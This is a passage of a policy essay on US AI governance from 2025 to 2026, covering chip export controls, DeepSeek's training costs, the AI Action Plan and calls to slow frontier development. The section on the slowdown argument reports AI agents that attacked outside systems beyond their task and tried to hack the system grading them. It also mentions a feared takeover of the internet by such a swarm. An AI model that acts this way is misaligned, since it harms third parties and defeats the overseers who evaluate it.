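
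The federal requirement to report large training runs depended on Biden's order, so it ended when that order was revoked as one item in a long list. The Diffusion Rule was based on export-control law, so ending it required a separate decision.

### DeepSeek's numbers

Also on 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, and anyone could download its weights. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected.

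DeepSeek had built R1 by further training V3, a model it released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

Many headlines took this figure for the cost of building the model. DeepSeek stated in the report that it covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek used its own cluster and priced the run at a hypothetical rental rate. The figure doesn't include the training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek put at $294,000, not counting the cost of V3, when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry,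 estimated from outside the company that DeepSeek's total spending on servers was about $1.6 billion.

The compute is easy to estimate. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a model) and each token, or fragment of text: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any given token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

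6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek spent 2.664 million of its GPU-hours on this main stage of training. Each chip would have had to average about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, around a third of its nominal speed and ordinary for a large run. The published figures are therefore consistent with one another, and a much larger secret run is not needed to explain the model.

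V3 used about a thirtieth of the 10^26 operations at which Biden's order would have required a report, and a sixth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, yet it beat GPT-4 on most tests. This was better evidence against fixed thresholds than Hooker or Newsom had in 2024. Thresholds still picked out the projects that used the most compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February, took several times 10^26 operations. But a regulator who looked only at models above 10^26 would have missed V3, which was close to the frontier.

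DeepSeek's result was also a problem for anyone who still wanted a pause. If the world had adopted the Future of Life Institute's 2023 proposal to stop all training runs larger than GPT-4's, V3 would have been legal. Yudkowsky had foreseen this difficulty when he asked for a ceiling that fell as algorithms improved. But a ceiling low enough to stop V3 would have required tracking clusters of 2,048 chips, which are far more common than clusters of 50,000.

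### Had export controls failed?

Some people concluded from DeepSeek's success that export controls had failed. A Chinese company had nearly caught up using weakened chips that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell in China, and scarcity may have pushed it to use them more efficiently. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May, saying that they had taken away much of his company's Chinese market and encouraged its Chinese rivals. Huang wanted to sell more chips to China, but his argument could still be right.

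Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so DeepSeek was roughly on trend in matching American models seven to ten months older at a lower cost. He argued that companies would spend the savings on training better models, and that those with more chips would gain more from each new technique. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything, which might arrive by 2026 or 2027, would require millions of chips, and he thought only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei had an interest too.

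Lennart Heim, by then at the research organisation RAND, had no such stake. In *The Rise of DeepSeek* (January 2025), he argued that it was too early to judge the controls. Nvidia could sell China the H800, which was close to the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes, until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. Chinese companies were still using data centres they had equipped before then. The controls would matter more when those companies needed to replace their chips, build much larger clusters or serve millions of users.

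Heim was right about the chips. V3 shows what a good team could do with hardware that was legal to buy at the time, so it is evidence about the loophole in the 2022 rules and very little evidence about the rules that closed it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which would be an odd thing to say if the controls had no effect.

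DeepSeek's V3 also weakened the optimistic view of export controls. Controls may limit how many experiments a Chinese company can run and how many customers it can serve, but nobody could reasonably expect them any longer to keep China from building capable models. DeepSeek's results could neither confirm nor refute Amodei's forecast that a large lead in chips would become decisive. The release also made the Diffusion Rule's control on weights look less useful, because there was less to gain from restricting American models if a Chinese one nearly as good was free to download.

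### The language of the race

Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Two weeks later, on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance addressed an international AI summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had been about safety, but Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He also argued that heavy regulation would favour established companies, which was a reasonable concern about some licensing schemes. China signed the summit's closing declaration, but the United States and Britain declined to.

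The White House then asked for advice on its action plan, and the three AI companies with the most prominent replies in March all wrote about competition with China.

OpenAI warned that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It wanted federal law to override state AI laws and a right to train on copyrighted material, and said the race would effectively be over without that right. It proposed keeping country tiers for chip exports but using them more to spread American AI among democracies. Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and that the Diffusion Rule overburdened American cloud companies. It also asked for federal law to override state AI laws and for room to train on copyrighted work.

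Anthropic asked for more government involvement than the others. It expected AI with the intellectual ability of a Nobel Prize winner as early as late 2026, and it wanted the government to keep testing models for national security risks. It reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even plainly malicious ones. It also wanted stricter chip controls, including a lower licence-free allowance for the middle group. None of the three asked for a limit on the pace of frontier development, although OpenAI's leaders had raised that possibility in 2023.

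Two of the companies had asked for federal law to override state laws, and in May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would hold American companies back against China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. State officials from both parties had opposed it, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, was concerned about its effect on laws protecting children and musicians. The competition argument was enough to get the proposal through the House, but not to persuade the Senate to stop states from acting on harms their voters already cared about.

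Some researchers thought that talk of a race was itself dangerous. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national drive to build superintelligence first. He warned that American leaders might provoke one by acting as though it existed, and would meanwhile have an excuse to skip safety work and avoid talks. He and Stephen Cave had given a similar warning in 2018, when there was still little sign of a race.

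China was certainly competing. Its government had announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and DeepSeek's stated goal was artificial general intelligence. But a country can want a strong AI industry without putting everything into reaching superintelligence first, and Beijing's policy put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. It is hard to separate the effect of the rhetoric from that of the chip controls, which came at the same time and gave Chinese leaders a more concrete reason to feel threatened. I find the objection more convincing as a warning that officials in Washington would stop asking whether China would slow down if they already believed it never would.

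### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its plan on 23 July under the title *Winning the Race*. According to the introduction, excerpted with comments by CNAS researchers in *Noteworthy* (2025), the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win it as it won the space race. The plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies, and most of these recommendations needed further action to take effect. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) contains the full list.

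Much of the plan aimed to remove domestic obstacles to AI. It called for agencies to find and repeal rules that hindered AI, and to review the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations for theories of liability that burdened it. Agencies were also to consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI-related funds, though the plan said Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw this as an attempt to partly achieve what the failed moratorium would have done, and noted that the effect would depend on how much funding the administration decided to call AI-related.

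The plan proposed getting data centres built faster by exempting them from some environmental reviews, opening federal land to them and keeping existing power stations running. Biden had also wanted more data centres, and had signed an order on AI infrastructure on 14 January. Trump replaced that order on the day the plan came out, according to the notes to the US Code on Counsel Stack.

Abroad, the plan reversed the emphasis of the Diffusion Rule and included no country caps. Commerce was to assemble packages of American chips, models and software for "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", on the theory that they would otherwise buy from rivals. Chilukuri thought that publicly seeking dominance would make it harder to persuade allies to depend on American technology, and the reaction to the Diffusion Rule lends his view some support.

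The plan was stricter about adversaries. It proposed

- exploring location verification, a technical check that an exported chip is in the country where it is supposed to be;
- working with intelligence agencies to find out where smugglers were diverting chips, and inspecting more buyers in those countries;
- controlling the component sub-systems of chipmaking machines, since existing rules covered the major machines but many of their parts could still reach China;
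- pressing allies to adopt matching controls, if necessary with tariffs or by applying American export rules to goods made abroad.

TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) reported that members of both parties in both houses of Congress welcomed location verification. It would extend an idea already in the Diffusion Rule, under which the government had asked some data-centre companies to show that they could locate their chips. Inspectors enforcing a pause would also need to know where chips were, but the plan recommended verification only to keep them out of "countries of concern". Earlier that month the administration had agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, which was in tension with the plan's language about denying adversaries compute.

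Much safety work survived under new justifications. The plan said that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposed research on interpreting and controlling them, mainly because the military could not rely on systems it could not predict. It also called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had been the AI Safety Institute until June, to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. One reason it gave was that adversaries would probably soon have whatever dangerous capabilities American models had. Almost all of this work was compatible with the pause letter.

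The AI Action Plan called for testing AI models "in partnership with" their developers, but nothing in it obliged a company to take part. The government would learn about American models from companies that volunteered, and about foreign projects from its intelligence agencies. It would know more about exported chips if location verification worked. Biden's order had required developers to report their training runs, test results and large clusters, and the plan did not restore those requirements.

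The plan also had no compute threshold, control on model weights or limit on training. An American company could start a training run ten times the old reporting threshold without having to tell the federal government. The plan did make a few proposals for allocating compute domestically, including cheaper access for universities and start-ups and priority access for the military in a national emergency. *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*, in the newsletter Interconnect, noted that the plan did not address cloud services. A Chinese company could therefore still rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy.

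## July 2025 to December 2026: chip sales to China and renewed calls to slow down

The AI Action Plan called for denying adversaries advanced compute, and in the same month the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again. Supporters of both policies wanted the United States to beat China. Some wanted to keep American chips away from Chinese developers, while others wanted to sell them chips to keep them dependent on American hardware and leave Huawei with fewer customers. Washington moved towards allowing sales until early 2026, then partly reversed course in November. Between those shifts, the heads of several leading AI companies said that frontier AI should advance more slowly.

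### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below BIS's October 2023 limits. It has about 15 per cent of an H100's processing power but faster memory, so it is much better suited to running large models than to training them. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip in China, and the company warned investors that this could cost it $5.5 billion. Huang lobbied against the restriction, and in July the administration promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the idea was to sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology.

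In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control law forbids charging for licences, so the deal was legally doubtful. It was also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the controls, because a payment to the US Treasury would not reduce any help the H20 gave the Chinese military.

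On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the sales. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and has more than six times the H20's processing power. Under a BIS rule in January 2026, officials could decide licence applications for chips up to roughly this level case by case, instead of refusing them almost automatically. Sellers had to show that American customers would not go short, send the chips to an independent laboratory in the United States for testing, and limit shipments to China to half of their US sales of the same product. Because the chips entered the United States for testing, the government could collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

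The cap on volume mattered most for the American lead, but it was loose. A company that sold a million H200s in the United States could send half a million to China, ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary middle-group country over three years.

Beijing was less eager to buy than Lutnick's theory required. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, citing proposals in Congress to track chips. In August officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. The Chinese government was evidently trying to end China's dependence on American chips even while it could still buy them.

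### Smuggled and rented chips

The proposals that worried the Chinese regulator included the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. It would give the Commerce Department six months after enactment to require location verification for exported AI chips. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had asked for a similar mandate in its advice on the Action Plan. The bill had not passed by early 2026, and location verification was still voluntary. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that estimates a chip's location by timing signals to the company's servers. The software may help legitimate customers track their chips, but smugglers have no reason to install it.

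Location verification would also miss a Chinese company that rented chips legally in another country. An interim BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to close this gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for AI.)

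Commerce's own enforcement was under suspicion. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that sells analysis of China, recounts the case of Megaspeed. This Singapore company was under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Commerce reportedly paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and for months put off adding Megaspeed to its list of restricted foreign companies. It listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November, after the affair became public. If the reports are right, Nvidia, which had billions of dollars at stake, was able to delay enforcement against one route by which its chips reached China.

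Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is a "total processing performance" of 12 million. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of nearly the same speed, almost three times the threshold. The threshold for clusters in Biden's 2023 order was around a hundred times higher.

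Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The control also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips, and operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. It formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

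Adding five countries because of smuggling is close to what the Carnegie Endowment article warned against in 2025, when it predicted that smugglers would move to other countries. The rental control avoids that problem because it applies worldwide, but it depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers.

### How large is the lead?

Rhodium estimated the United States' lead in compute under looser and tighter controls. It compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms in any country. In the looser scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and Chinese firms rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the tighter one, Washington enforces the controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The results for 2030 depend heavily on how quickly China can increase its chip production.

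| US compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Tighter controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group thought a muddled path between the two was most likely, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep changing. The figures measure hardware but not how well each side uses its chips, which is what had surprised people about DeepSeek.

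### Testing for cyber capability

American developers faced no comparable controls at home. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised concern about AI-assisted hacking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks developers to give the government 30 days with a new frontier model before releasing it to trusted partners such as infrastructure companies. Agencies led by the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, using classified tests of how well a model can attack or defend computer systems.

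The compute threshold in Biden's 2023 order let developers know before a training run whether they would have to report. A capability test can't be run until there is a model to test, and if the test is secret, the developer may not know what result to expect. But a test can identify an efficient model like V3, which partly addresses Newsom and Hooker's complaint about compute thresholds.

More importantly, the earlier reports were compulsory, while participation in the new testing is voluntary. Congressional Research Service analysts warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, or if 30 days were too short to find the dangers. Tests for cyber capability may also reveal little about whether a model could help make a pathogen or would resist human control. The analysts noted, though, that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced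 cyber capabilities. That precedent would presumably influence a company's decision about whether to volunteer.

### The slowdown argument returns

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The proposed ban had no time limit or compute threshold. Omitting a threshold avoided the problem that DeepSeek had created for fixed thresholds, but left open how an inspector would recognise a project that had to stop.

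In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, but they did not yet ask for a slowdown itself. Some went further in their personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who called for coordination to slow what he described as a deadly race. The statement is more credible as a warning because the signatories work for the companies that a slowdown would restrain, though a limit on every company would hurt their employers less than one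 they adopted alone.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Four days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing the rate at which AI models improve. He denied that this vindicated the 2023 letter. A pause in 2023 "made little sense", he wrote, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He argued that models at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, and that studying them to learn about the dangers of later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

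Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. Current models had also become good subjects for safety research, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

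The 2023 letter contained an answer to Amodei's question. Its signatories wanted to use the time to write shared safety protocols, set up audits and build regulators. His objection is reasonable for research that requires capable models, but much weaker for building institutions. He signed the July 2026 statement, which said the world lacked the tools to pace AI. Governments could have started on chip tracking, inspection and auditing in 2023 without waiting for a model capable of hacking.

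His plan has three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
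- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed a law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set "speed limits" to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely, and govern the pace of frontier progress more generally.

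### The response

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the September essay within hours. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, thought the replies looked almost coordinated and warned against overlooking the competitive, financial and political interests behind them. All three men, like Amodei, lead companies at or near the frontier. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement among the leaders to slow down could also keep them in the lead. Embedded evaluators would help show whether companies were slowing down, but not whether the terms were fair to smaller rivals.

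Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chaired a White House advisory council, told the companies they could agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it. Amodei had pointed out that competition law makes some such agreements risky without government help. But nothing prevented Anthropic from slowing down by itself, and the first step it committed to was about access rather than speed.

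Trump rejected the idea the day after the essay appeared. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and, according to the Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence are part of 'sick conspiracy'* (2026), said he was the only guardrail AI needed. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted Congress to help slow development. Amodei had dinner with Trump on 27 September but did not persuade him. Kitson (2026) reported in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* that the president still thought strict regulation could let China overtake the United States.

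Two days after the dinner, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, whereas California's SB 1047 would have made outside audits compulsory from 2026. None of the layers limits the pace of development.

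Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies had a great deal of money at stake in continued progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and saw a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Nvidia sold chips to most of the industry. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which is a good reason to want more than a promise from the companies.

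At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout.

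### Would a lead in chips make a slowdown possible?

Amodei's plan connects the slowdown argument to the competition argument. If the United States is far enough ahead in compute, it can slow down without losing its lead, and China may prefer a mutual limit to falling further behind. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic has also argued for tighter compute controls on Chinese developers and for stopping them from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic would gain commercially from both measures.

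Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, countered that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips and make the United States miss a chance to keep China dependent. Nvidia stood to gain from looser controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also criticizes the controls and traces them partly to the idea of compute governance.

Rhodium's figures allow a rough test. Suppose the chip controls are the only reason Chinese production grows quickly instead of slowly. The United States would then have five times China's compute in 2030 under either tighter or looser controls, provided that the two scenarios assume similar growth in Chinese production. Tighter controls would still have given it a larger lead in 2027, when Amodei thinks a lead would matter most. So someone who prefers looser controls on these numbers must care more about what happens after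 2030, or about keeping the power to cut China off. Renting chips preserves that power better than selling H200s, because a cloud company can end a customer's access but Nvidia cannot take back a chip.

It is less clear how much time a lead would provide. If the cost of a given level of ability keeps falling fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated in January 2025, a country with a fixed amount of compute would need log(12)/log(4) years, or about 22 months, to match what a rival can do today with twelve times as much. For a sevenfold lead, the figure is 17 months. Tighter controls in 2027 would therefore add roughly five months, if American developers stood still and everything else stayed equal. The 22- and 17-month figures are probably too high, because progress has sped up since Amodei's estimate and Chinese developers can learn from published methods and American models.

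An American lead does not by itself give China a reason to agree to a limit. Washington could offer to relax the export controls in return for inspections, but Amodei wants to keep them in place during the talks. In return for slowing down, China would get a slower American frontier and less risk of an accident, but the controls, its main grievance, would remain. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war. Coxon was more hopeful, saying that Chinese researchers were studying the same problems and might reach the same conclusion. Chinese leaders might accept a mutual limit with the controls still in force if they come to fear losing control of AI as much as he does. But tighter controls will make them harder to persuade if they see pacing mainly as a way to preserve an American lead.
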